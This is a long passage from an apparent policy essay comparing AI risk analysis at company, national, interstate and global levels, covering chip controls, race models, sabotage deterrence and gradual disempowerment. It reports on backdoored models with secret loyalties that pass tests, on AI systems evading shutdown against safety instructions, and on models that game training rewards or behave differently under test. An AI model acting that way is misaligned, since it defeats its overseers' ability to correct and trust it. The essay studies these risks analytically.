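
The US government has begun to use its influence over infrastructure. CGTN (2026) reported in June that a new executive order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA to set up a clearinghouse with industry and the operators of critical infrastructure to find software flaws and ways of fixing them. According to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*, three companies have also agreed to let the Commerce Department's AI centre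 test early versions of their models before release.

Both arrangements are voluntary. President Biden's 2023 order required companies to share safety test results with the government, but Trump cancelled it on his first day back in office. An analyst who assumes a state has the power to inspect models should therefore check whether any law grants it, and whether that law would survive a change of government.

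In the UK, much of that law is missing. *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, organises its criticism around ten gaps. They include the lack of statutory powers to get access to models, of mandatory incident reporting and of a power to stop. The first gap listed is the lack of a definition of the harms and of how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic's policy has no numerical limit on risk either, so one is missing at both the company and the national level.

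### Harm abroad and dependence on others

A national analysis tends to leave out people who live elsewhere. Suppose that publishing a model's weights brings a country $5 billion of business but causes $1 billion of fraud at home and $8 billion abroad. The country gains $4 billion, but the world as a whole loses $4 billion. Officials can overlook the $8 billion without being callous if they count only domestic losses.

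Some governments mention risks to humanity as well as to their own country. China Daily (2025) quoted a Shanghai researcher on Framework 2.0 who spoke of guarding national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. Version 3.0 also lists dangers to human survival, and acknowledges that developers of open models can't repair every copy after release. These statements matter less than whether foreign losses change a decision. TC260 grades risks by factors that include where people use the system, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. A system used widely abroad might score higher for extent of use, but the framework's main readers are ministries responsible only for their own country.

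Dependence also looks different from each side of the national boundary. In a White House (2025) release on the Action Plan, Secretary of State Marco Rubio wanted to ensure that "the world continues to run on American technology". In an American analysis that is prosperity, but in a New Zealand analysis it could be a single point of failure controlled by a foreign government. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that the US delegation at the February 2026 summit rejected global governance of AI in favour of "real AI sovereignty" and offered allies American systems. A country that buys one may keep its data at home but still need American chips, updates and permission.

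China offers a different kind of supply, based on open-source AI. Its plan, described in China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), encourages countries to build open-source AI communities together and promises better access to computing power. China can't switch off a model whose weights are already on a computer in New Zealand. However, a country that uses the model inherits its flaws, and Sheehan and Singer note that Framework 2.0 itself warned that defects in open models could spread to everything built on them. Small countries can use open models to depend less on a supplier's continued permission, but they then depend more on the quality of the models. A national strategy that takes foreign models for granted gives them no way to compare these two kinds of dependence.

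### When the danger is inside the state

National analysis usually treats the state as one actor with one interest. Singer warned that people who study the international system turn states into black boxes, and national strategists can make the same mistake about their own country. The mistake is serious if the danger is that a few people will take over the government.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought, explain why AI might make this easier. People who seized power in the past needed many others to cooperate. Soldiers had to follow orders, officials had to keep the country running, and enough of them could refuse. AI systems that can do the work of soldiers and officials would remove that check. The paper identifies three ways this could happen:

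- A head of state replaces people in the army and civil service with AI systems that are loyal to the leader personally.
- Someone at a developer, or someone who has broken in, gives models a secret loyalty. The models pass tests, the army and government adopt them, and they may pass the loyalty on to the models they help to build.
- A small group gets exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, cyberattacks or designing weapons.

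Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties and that several institutions share access to the most powerful systems. They also want rules that require military AI to follow the law and prevent any one official from controlling too much of it.

This argument describes a mechanism, and nobody has yet used AI in this way to take over a country. The frequency of ordinary coups is only a limited guide to the risk. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempts from 1950 to 2010, about half of them successful, but few were in rich democracies. If the mechanism is right, that record is less reassuring than it looks, because one reason coups fail in such countries is that so many people would have to go along with them.

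The steps a government takes for fear of falling behind a rival can make a coup easier. It may gather the best researchers into one secret project, put AI into the armed forces quickly and keep the strongest models for itself. Each step might be justified against a foreign threat, but each also concentrates power at home. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent to President Trump on 9 September by a group of AI policy advocates, objected to a confidential process that would give the federal government priority access to leading models, and asked for the framework behind it to be made public. Government testers may have good reasons for early access, but if no legislature or court knows the terms, nobody outside the executive can tell whether it uses the models only for testing.

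Risk registers are unlikely to capture the danger from ministers, because the officials who compile them work for ministers and are poorly placed to score that danger.

### Chip export controls before and after others respond

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to export the most advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China. In a purely national analysis, the argument for this rule is that training a leading model takes many chips, American companies design the best ones, and a rival with fewer chips will have weaker AI.

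Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded by producing slower versions that fell within the limits, and the US tightened the limits a year later. In December 2024, a day after another round of American controls, China banned exports to the US of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. It did not suspend the ban until November 2025. The US also relaxed its limits in December 2025, when President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip in return for a quarter of the revenue.

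Chinese developers also used data centres in other countries to rent the chips they couldn't import. To stop this, the US has to control who uses the chips in those data centres, as well as where companies sell them. Smuggling is another way around the controls, and US prosecutors have charged several people with it.

Whether a ban on chip exports to a rival helps depends mainly on how it affects the rival's own chip industry. Suppose the rival imports 100 units of computing power each year and makes 20 at home. Without a ban, home production grows 10 per cent a year. With a ban, the rival's government guarantees local chipmakers a market, and their output doubles every year.

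| Year | No ban | Ban, but the rival rents 40 units abroad | Ban on imports and renting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 60 | 20 |
| 2 | 122 | 80 | 40 |
| 3 | 124 | 120 | 80 |
| 4 | 127 | 200 | 160 |

If the rival did not respond and its home production kept growing by 10 per cent a year, the full ban would cut its computing power by 83 per cent in the first year and 79 per cent in the fourth. If the rival does respond, the ban works for three years and backfires in the fourth. A rule against renting makes the ban much more effective during those three years, but in this example the ban still backfires in the fourth.

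The result depends on the growth rate. If the ban makes home production grow by 50 per cent a year instead of doubling, the rival under the full ban stays behind the no-ban case until the sixth year. If production would have doubled every year anyway, because the rival had already decided to make its own chips, the ban never backfires and leaves the rival with 100 fewer units every year.

The real figures are unknown, but there is evidence that the controls constrained Chinese developers at first. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been the company's problem and that the ban on advanced chips was. A company has some reason to exaggerate how much a rule harms it. The remark also came less than two years after the controls began, so it doesn't show what happens once Chinese chipmakers have had time to expand.

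Losses in third countries are easy to overlook. If an American rule made a data centre in Malaysia turn away its Chinese customers, the data centre and the people who might have worked there would bear part of the cost. Neither loss appears in a comparison of American and Chinese computing power.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the controls can answer that they expected China to respond. This is one reason the US restricts chipmaking machines as well as chips, since a rival without the machines will find it harder to double its output. They can add that China's effort to make its own chips began well before 2022, and that a temporary lead is worth having if the most dangerous years for AI come soon. On that view, the fourth row of the table matters less than the first three. This is a strong reply, but it requires the government to say how it will use the time, because spending a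 three-year lead on better safeguards reduces risk and spending it on faster releases might not.

A broader argument for starting from the nation is that a government answers to its own citizens, who can vote it out, and has the courts, inspectors and police to carry out its decisions. No comparable authority exists for the world. A country that falls too far behind may also lose the expertise to test foreign models and the influence to negotiate over them. Even Chinese state media, which call for global cooperation, assign most of the work to governments and companies. Experts in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) stress that AI risks cross borders and that nobody can cope with them alone, but the system they describe is one in which Chinese regulators set the rules and Chinese companies carry them out.

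Action by one nation can also make others safer. If the American clearinghouse finds a flaw in widely used software and the makers fix it, a hospital in New Zealand that installs the update is safer too, even if the American analysis didn't count its patients. Defence of this kind follows the best-shot rule, and here a national analysis leads to much the same decision as a global one. The two analyses lead to different decisions when a country's safety depends on others having less of something, as it does with chips.

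## Risk analysis of competing states

At this level, the analyst studies how states respond to one another. A national analysis may take a rival's reaction to chip controls as given, but here the analyst also has to explain it. Some dangers can be seen only at this level. For example, each government may take precautions that make sense given what it fears from the others, but that together leave all of them less safe.

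### Accidents, misuse and structure

Until 2019, most people who wrote about AI risk divided it into accidents, in which a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, in which someone uses a system unethically. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued for adding structural risk, which arises from the incentives and relations among actors, even when none of them errs or intends harm. A more careful engineer might prevent an accident and a less malicious user would prevent a misuse, but a structural risk would often stay much the same whoever was in charge. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving.

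Structural causes can also contribute to an ordinary accident. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person it had detected early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking, partly because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) treats races as an amplifier of other kinds of risk. That describes the Uber crash well, but states can also end up in a war that begins without any accident or misuse.

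Competing states can move closer to war through a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe. Missile submarines, for example, deter a nuclear attack because an enemy can't find them all, so some would survive to retaliate. Suppose State A builds an AI system that tracks submarines, intending only to guard its own ports. State B can't be sure that the system won't find its whole fleet, so it builds more missiles and keeps them ready to fire at short notice. State A now has more to fear. In a crisis, State B might fire early because it expects to lose its missiles if it waits.

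It is uncertain whether AI could find the submarines. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat even detection methods devised by a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human). Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that a mistaken fear of a first strike could still make states quick to shoot.

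### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. It has n teams, which could be companies or states. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

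A team scores 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team scores 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and taking the win from a rival is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won anyway 1/n of the time, and in those cases it has made its own AI more dangerous, at an expected cost of ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

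s × e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1

With µ = 2 and enmity e = 1, two teams each choose complete safety and the chance of disaster is zero, but five teams each choose a safety level of 0.4 and the chance is 60 per cent. Adding teams raises the danger here because each team is less likely to win and so risks less by cutting precautions, while the gain from edging ahead stays the same. If enmity falls to 0.5, the five teams raise their safety level to 0.8 and the chance of disaster drops to 20 per cent.

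The model also gives the chance of disaster when teams know more (still with µ = 2 and e = 1):

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

When every team's capability is public, the leader sets its safety according to its lead over the runner-up. A leader that is 0.25 ahead must cut its safety to 0.25, which leaves a 75 per cent chance of disaster. If it chose a higher level, the runner-up could win by choosing a lower one and still have some chance of a working AI. A leader that is at least 1 ahead can choose complete safety, but with two teams the lead is smaller than that three-quarters of the time. Teams that don't know any team's capability can't tell when a race is close, so they don't make these drastic cuts.

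Adding teams can lower the chance of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks, and the best of five teams is seldom weak. With µ = 6 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 2 per cent for two teams and 0.5 per cent for five.

The model gives some support to an argument for racing. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that a healthy American lead would leave room to slow down and make AI safe, and in the model a leader that is far enough ahead does so. Rendall and colleagues object that the argument assumes China would neither attack first nor refuse American terms, and that Washington would use its lead to improve safety. The lead also has to be large, because a country that races and gains only a narrow lead ends up in the most dangerous position in the model.

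### What later models change

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let luck play a part in a race between two states. If a state's score is higher than its rival's by d, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

where m measures how decisive a small lead is. With d = 0.5, the stronger state wins 62 per cent of the time if m is 1 and 99 per cent of the time if m is 10. Public knowledge of capabilities then has two effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, and states that discover they are close cut their precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is less dangerous than private knowledge unless small leads are highly decisive. So the warning about information depends on whether one extra month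 of progress would settle the contest, which nobody knows for AI.

Teams in both models choose their safety level once, whereas the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adjust their speed continuously. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, a safety threshold, representing what researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a steady rate. When the more advanced firm passes it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race if that risk is low, but if it is high, the leader waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can sustain itself.

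Hidden progress makes restraint harder in this model, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices. The 2013 paper reached the opposite conclusion. Knowing a rival's capability is dangerous if a state can use the knowledge only to decide how far to cut corners, but it helps if states can watch each other and respond.

Later work mostly agrees with the original on the effect of the number of competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which firms put more of a fixed pool of resources into speed when the pool is divided among more of them.

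At e = 1, teams in the 2013 model consider a disaster no worse than a rival's victory. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let states consider it far worse, and a simplified version of their model shows why this matters. Two equal states each choose to race or to pause for safety. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 0, and a disaster costs both states C. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of disaster, the figure that Roussel and colleagues use. Suppose also that a state that races against one that pauses wins 90 per cent of the time. One state's expected score is then:

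| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **It pauses** | 0.5 | 0.1 − 0.135C |
| **It races** | 0.765 − 0.135C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

If C is below about 2, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if both paused. If C is above about 22, pausing is always better. Between those values, each state wants to pause if its rival pauses and to race if its rival races, so the outcome depends on trust. Roussel and colleagues also find that when one state is well ahead, the leader can pause while the laggard races to overtake it.

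They argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger, and cite open letters and opinion polls. Letters and polls are weak evidence about C, the model's term for the cost as governments see it, because a majority of Americans can favour a pause while the president does not.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments that don't fear a disaster enough to pause might still hold back because they fear one another. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes this kind of deterrence as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers hold back because an attack would bring retaliation. Under MAIM, a state that sees a rival bidding for dominance through AI disables the rival's project. It has a reason to do so whether it expects the rival to keep control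 of the AI and dominate everyone, or to lose control and endanger everyone. Because each state can foresee that its own project would be disabled, none bids for dominance.

The methods escalate in stages. States begin by spying on AI developers. They might then secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often, and after that launch open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply. The next stage is missile strikes on data centres, and the last is threats against targets unrelated to AI.

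Suppose C is 1 in the table above. Racing against a state that pauses is then worth 0.63, more than the 0.5 from pausing. Now suppose the other state has a one in four chance of sabotaging the project, and that successful sabotage would leave the racing state with a score of 0.1. The expected value of racing falls to just under 0.5, so the state does slightly better to pause. A modest threat can therefore deter a state that would otherwise race, provided sabotage would leave it worse off than pausing would have.

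The proposal assumes that rivals can notice a dangerous project in time, distinguish it from a data centre that serves ordinary customers, and stop it, and that each knows the other is willing to act. Hendrycks and colleagues also assume that only rational governments will control large numbers of advanced chips, and that nobody can protect a project well enough to keep rivals from stopping it. They estimate that burying a huge data centre would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They add that spies could sabotage it during construction.

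Critics doubt that sabotage would stay limited. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that if developers learn to resist cyberattacks, only the threat of missiles remains, which would be dangerously unstable. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless, especially while many officials regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think either country might take the risk if the other's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. But a threat that becomes credible only then may come too late to deter anyone.

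Hendrycks and colleagues answer some of this in advance. They think missile strikes are probably unnecessary, and suggest that states develop better cyberweapons to avoid needing them. States could also tell each other how they would respond to particular actions, build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. The threat of sabotage would give governments a reason to accept inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site complies. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that MAIM describes the position the leading AI powers are already in, and they don't expect the standoff to last for decades.

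Developers' weak security supports the case for MAIM on one point. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the non-profit AI Futures Project, judged in August that Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against current AI agents. A developer that improves its security reduces the risk of theft, but if it keeps out foreign governments as well as criminals, it also removes the vulnerability on which MAIM depends. Risk analysis of a single developer therefore conflicts here with risk analysis of competing states. Hendrycks and colleagues also want developers to keep models away from terrorists, which would require security that stops terrorists but still lets in a superpower.

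### Two companies and two governments in AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional account of how superintelligence might arrive. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its four main actors are the leading American developer, "OpenBrain", the leading Chinese developer, "DeepCent", and the two governments behind them.

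*Introducing AI 2027*, a summary by one of the co-authors, describes a scenario in which AI agents become good enough at coding in 2027 to speed up AI research itself. The US government sees how this could help in cyberwarfare and begins to work with the AI companies much as it does with defence contractors. China steals the weights of the leading American model and stays almost level. Both countries then cut corners on safety and automate their economies despite public objections.

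*AI 2027* has so few actors that a reader can follow how one decision leads to the next. The theft of model weights shrinks the American lead, and a leader with a small lead has a strong reason to cut precautions, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. A developer's safety framework treats stolen weights as a danger because thieves might misuse them. *AI 2027* adds that a theft can also change how carefully the victim behaves.

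*AI 2027* also gives other actors little to do. OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind it, close enough to add pressure. But OpenBrain makes most of the important choices, so the risks from several developers don't accumulate as they would in a real industry. According to a footnote, DeepCent stands in for several strong Chinese projects, including those of DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba, so the story leaves out the rivalry among them. The public objects but doesn't change the outcome. Formal models also simplify the set of actors. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has two players, though it acknowledges that the real race may also include private actors and smaller states.

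The forecasters have since moved their dates both earlier and later. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August the group found that progress was about 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*. At 75 per cent of that pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

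The story's predictions about governments have been less accurate than its predictions about technology. In a passage headed "China Wakes Up", the Chinese state brings the country's AI projects together in mid-2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concludes that this has not yet happened. The update also states that the group's forecasts assume AI will advance as fast as is technically possible. The forecasts therefore leave out any government decision to slow down.

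In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a sequel, *AI 2040*, in which governments make that decision. *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It also calls for spreading power across more companies and countries, Axios reported. A plan to prevent a race involves more actors than a prediction of one, because a lasting agreement needs the consent of people whom a forecaster can treat as minor.

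### Inside the governments

A treaty needs consent at home as well as abroad. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which leaders bargain both with foreign governments and with their own legislators, officials and interest groups. An agreement is possible only if it falls within both countries' "win-sets", the terms that each side could get approved at home.

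Suppose the United States and China are negotiating a slowdown that would preserve an American lead of some months. China could accept a lead of up to four months, and the American negotiators would settle for three, but Congress insists on six. The negotiators can agree on terms, but the treaty fails because Congress won't ratify them. A model that treats each state as a single player would predict a deal. Putnam also noticed that a narrow win-set (the range of agreements a legislature would ratify) can help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that the legislature will accept nothing less.

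Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* makes a similar criticism of the sequel. The concessions that would attract Beijing, access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington would find hardest to accept. Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American advantage as containment. Better inspection would help each side check the other's compliance, but it wouldn't settle which side gets to be ahead.

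Analysts who look only at rivalry can also miss dangers that would exist without it. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team that chooses complete safety never causes a disaster, so every disaster comes from competition. Real developers can't choose complete safety. Rendall and colleagues describe AI systems that knowingly break rules to earn rewards in training, or change their behaviour when they recognise a test. A country with no rivals would have to solve those problems too. If a lone project had a 10 per cent chance of disaster and a race raised it to 15 per cent, ending the race would remove only a third of the risk.

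### Whether there is a race

A belief that a race exists can help to start one. In the table of pausing and racing, suppose that C is 5, so that each state prefers to pause if the other does. Racing becomes the better choice once a state thinks its rival is more than 62 per cent likely to be racing. If speeches and reports raise its estimate from 50 to 70 per cent, it will start racing even though its rival has changed nothing. When the rival notices, it has good reason to race too.

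Rendall and colleagues worry that American talk of a race could have this effect on China. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that "US-associated actors" constructed and promoted almost the entire story that China is racing to superintelligence. Technology companies do much of the lobbying, and they gain if their government fears a foreign rival. The claim may still be true, but a government that relies on these companies for information about China should look for other sources.

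There is evidence of a race on the American side. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended developing artificial general intelligence through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins, and his administration's strategy, discussed above, aims for dominance. Yet the same government has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling chips to China, which is hard to reconcile with an all-out race. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities, and the heads of several rival American developers voiced support, according to Fudenberg and Koh.

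The clearest sign that China is in a race comes from a company. Roussel and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. Inferring the state's aims from one company's ambitions would be the fallacy of composition. Chinese models are only months behind American ones, but a country can follow closely for commercial reasons without trying to reach superintelligence first.

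Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also do not see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. A hidden programme is possible, but one that needed enormous data centres would be difficult to conceal. Chinese newspapers do little to settle whether China is racing. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* found that mainstream outlets left out the story's superintelligence race with the United States, but could not establish whether the state, an editor or a cautious writer was responsible.

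The evidence suggests that companies are racing one another and that the two states are competing broadly over chips, markets and military technology, but it does not show that both governments are racing to build superintelligence. In the trust game, a state that mistakes a commercial contest for a race to superintelligence may decide against a pause that its rival would have matched.

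## Risk analysis at the level of the whole world

A risk analysis of the whole world includes every person, company and country. A developer can take its competitors' behavior as given, and a government can do the same with other governments, but a global analyst has to explain what all of them do and count losses wherever they occur. One drawback is that analysts have only one world to study.

### How a global assessment is made

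In 2022 the US Congress ordered an assessment of threats that could set back civilisation within 30 years. The Department of Homeland Security and the emergency agency FEMA gave the job to RAND. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covered six threats: AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes.

Congress chose most of that list. The law also covered emerging technologies in general, which the RAND team narrowed to AI and synthetic biology. Severe solar storms got no chapter because they were not in the law. The team searched research databases by keyword and read only unclassified work. This method works less well for AI than for asteroids, because companies keep much of the best evidence on AI to themselves, while astronomers write freely about asteroids.

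To judge severity, Willis and colleagues started from the law's definition, which covers events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide. They also considered a more precise threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, but cancer meets it every year and a slow decline in the quality of government might never do so. They therefore looked at four kinds of consequence: deaths, damage to ecosystems, damage to economies and governments, and lost human capability, such as people's control over their surroundings. They also counted harm that builds up slowly, for example as AI spreads through critical infrastructure.

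Likelihood was harder to judge. Geologists put the chance of a supereruption at 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or about 0.2 per cent over 30 years. Estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80 per cent. For AI, the team gave no estimate of its own but reported several surveys. In one, 80 participants, 32 of them with expertise in AI, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5 per cent. That would make an AI catastrophe about 25 times as likely as a supereruption, but the survey collected opinions, not physical evidence like that behind the geologists' estimate.

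For this reason, Willis and colleagues did not rank the threats by probability. They described how each might unfold and used ratings of high, medium or low confidence to show how well anyone understands the path from a disaster to collapse or recovery. They note that low confidence does not mean low probability. They also describe a disagreement about how much weight to give people who might live in the distant future, which no evidence will settle.

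They concluded that AI could make other catastrophes more likely, but found no compelling evidence that it could disempower humanity within 30 years, and called such scenarios "thought exercises". That was a defensible reading of the published evidence in 2024, but it quickly became outdated. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites laboratory tests in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. This behavior is far from a takeover, but it is some evidence for the risk of one.

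The RAND assessment appears to have no official successor, and the law requires a new assessment only every ten years. Several groups have done related work since. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 experts based in the United States which laws and policies would best prevent an AI catastrophe, and reported the results in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*. The Federation of American Scientists published *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a briefing book for American policymakers, and a companion report, *Converging Risks* (2026), which divides risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence.

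### Two international reports

World leaders at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain asked for what became the *International AI Safety Report*. More than 100 experts contributed to the edition by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, who commented on drafts, but the writers had the final say. This edition covers only "emerging risks", those that arise with the most capable AI. The previous one also covered bias, privacy, copyright and damage to the environment.

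The UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel on AI in 2025 and, according to the United Nations, appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026. The panel published its preliminary report in July, and a comprehensive one is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

| | RAND assessment, 2024 | International AI Safety Report, 2026 | UN panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it | US Congress | Governments at the 2023 summit | UN General Assembly |
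| What counts as catastrophe | Serious harm to civilisation worldwide | No set threshold | No set threshold |
| Probability of an AI catastrophe | Quotes surveys, gives no estimate of its own | Scenarios and forecasts, but no overall figure | None |
| Who should act | The United States and other countries | No policy recommendations | Options for governments, but no prescriptions |

The two international reports are less independent than they look. Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and at least two of the UN panel's members were senior advisers to the other report, which the panel cites repeatedly. Both describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that wait for proof may act too late. The dilemma is real, but their agreement adds little to the case for it.

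### The production web

Assessments of this kind summarise risks that researchers have already studied. The scenarios that need the whole world as their unit are newer, and several began as thought experiments. The AI researcher Andrew Critch described one of the best known, the "production web", in a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*:

1. Companies buy AI tools that recommend business decisions, and managers find that the tools can do most of a manager's job.
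2. Companies that automate more of their decisions work faster and more cheaply, so the others have to follow or shrink.
3. Automated companies in materials, construction, energy and manufacturing trade more and more with one another, until together they no longer need anyone else.
4. Goods become cheap and plentiful. Regulators can't follow the transactions, and courts struggle to find a customer who has suffered harm.
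5. People eventually realise that the companies are not serving their long-term interests, but by then they depend on them for basic needs and can't shut them down.
6. The companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

Grey and Segerie class scenarios like this as systemic risks, which can arise without any single AI system behaving badly. The scenario also doesn't require every manager to give in to the temptation to automate. If automated companies start with 10 per cent of the economy and grow by 20 per cent a year while the rest grow by 2 per cent, the automated companies will have 36 per cent after ten years and 74 per cent after twenty, even if no company switches from one group to the other.

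There is some evidence for the early steps. According to the United Nations panel, AI developers reportedly use AI to write 75 per cent of their new code, although software companies are unusually quick to adopt such tools. The closest evidence for the last step is a simulation in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), in which groups of AI agents shared resources such as a lake full of fish. Most of the models tested took too much and exhausted the supply. Those models are more than two years old, and the simulation had no government to protect the lake.

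The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that the story depends on a failure to align the individual systems. If each company's AI did what its owners wanted, owners who saw that they were in danger would tell it to stop. Critch's account suggests the reply that the process continues whichever company drops out, because competitors take over its business. This reply is strong for a single owner but weaker for a government, which could stop many companies at once, so the scenario also depends on governments being too slow, too divided or too dependent to act.

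### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains why governments might fail to act. Votes and consumer choices help keep large institutions serving people, but so does the institutions' need for workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI can fill those roles, institutions will no longer need people for them.

The process starts when companies replace workers with cheaper AI, so wages make up less of national income and strikes lose their force. The state then collects more of its revenue from AI companies and less from workers, which gives it less reason to keep citizens healthy, educated and content. AI also produces more of the news, entertainment and companionship that shape what people want. Each change makes the others harder to resist, since rich companies can influence politics, and governments and companies can both influence culture.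 Eventually, people can no longer change course. This can happen without any AI system deceiving anyone or seeking power. Davidson and colleagues feared that plotters could use AI to do without the cooperation of soldiers and officials, but in this scenario the need for people's cooperation disappears even though nobody plots to remove it.

The first link has the most evidence, but that evidence is mixed. The United Nations panel cites one forecast in which full automation raises output roughly tenfold while labour's share of income falls from about 60 per cent towards zero. A conservative forecast is that AI will add less than 1 per cent to productivity over ten years. Among Americans aged 22 to 25, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15 per cent relative to other workers. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put this gap at 19 per cent. Danish data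 show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages, which suggests that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions.

For the second link, Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil money and depend little on taxing their citizens. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared countries and found that those with more oil wealth tend to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over long periods and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. The evidence on culture is thinner. The UN panel cites a study of 37 countries in which language models gave more favourable ratings to countries with tighter control of the media. This suggests that a government can influence AI through the text that models learn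 from, but not that citizens lose power as a result.

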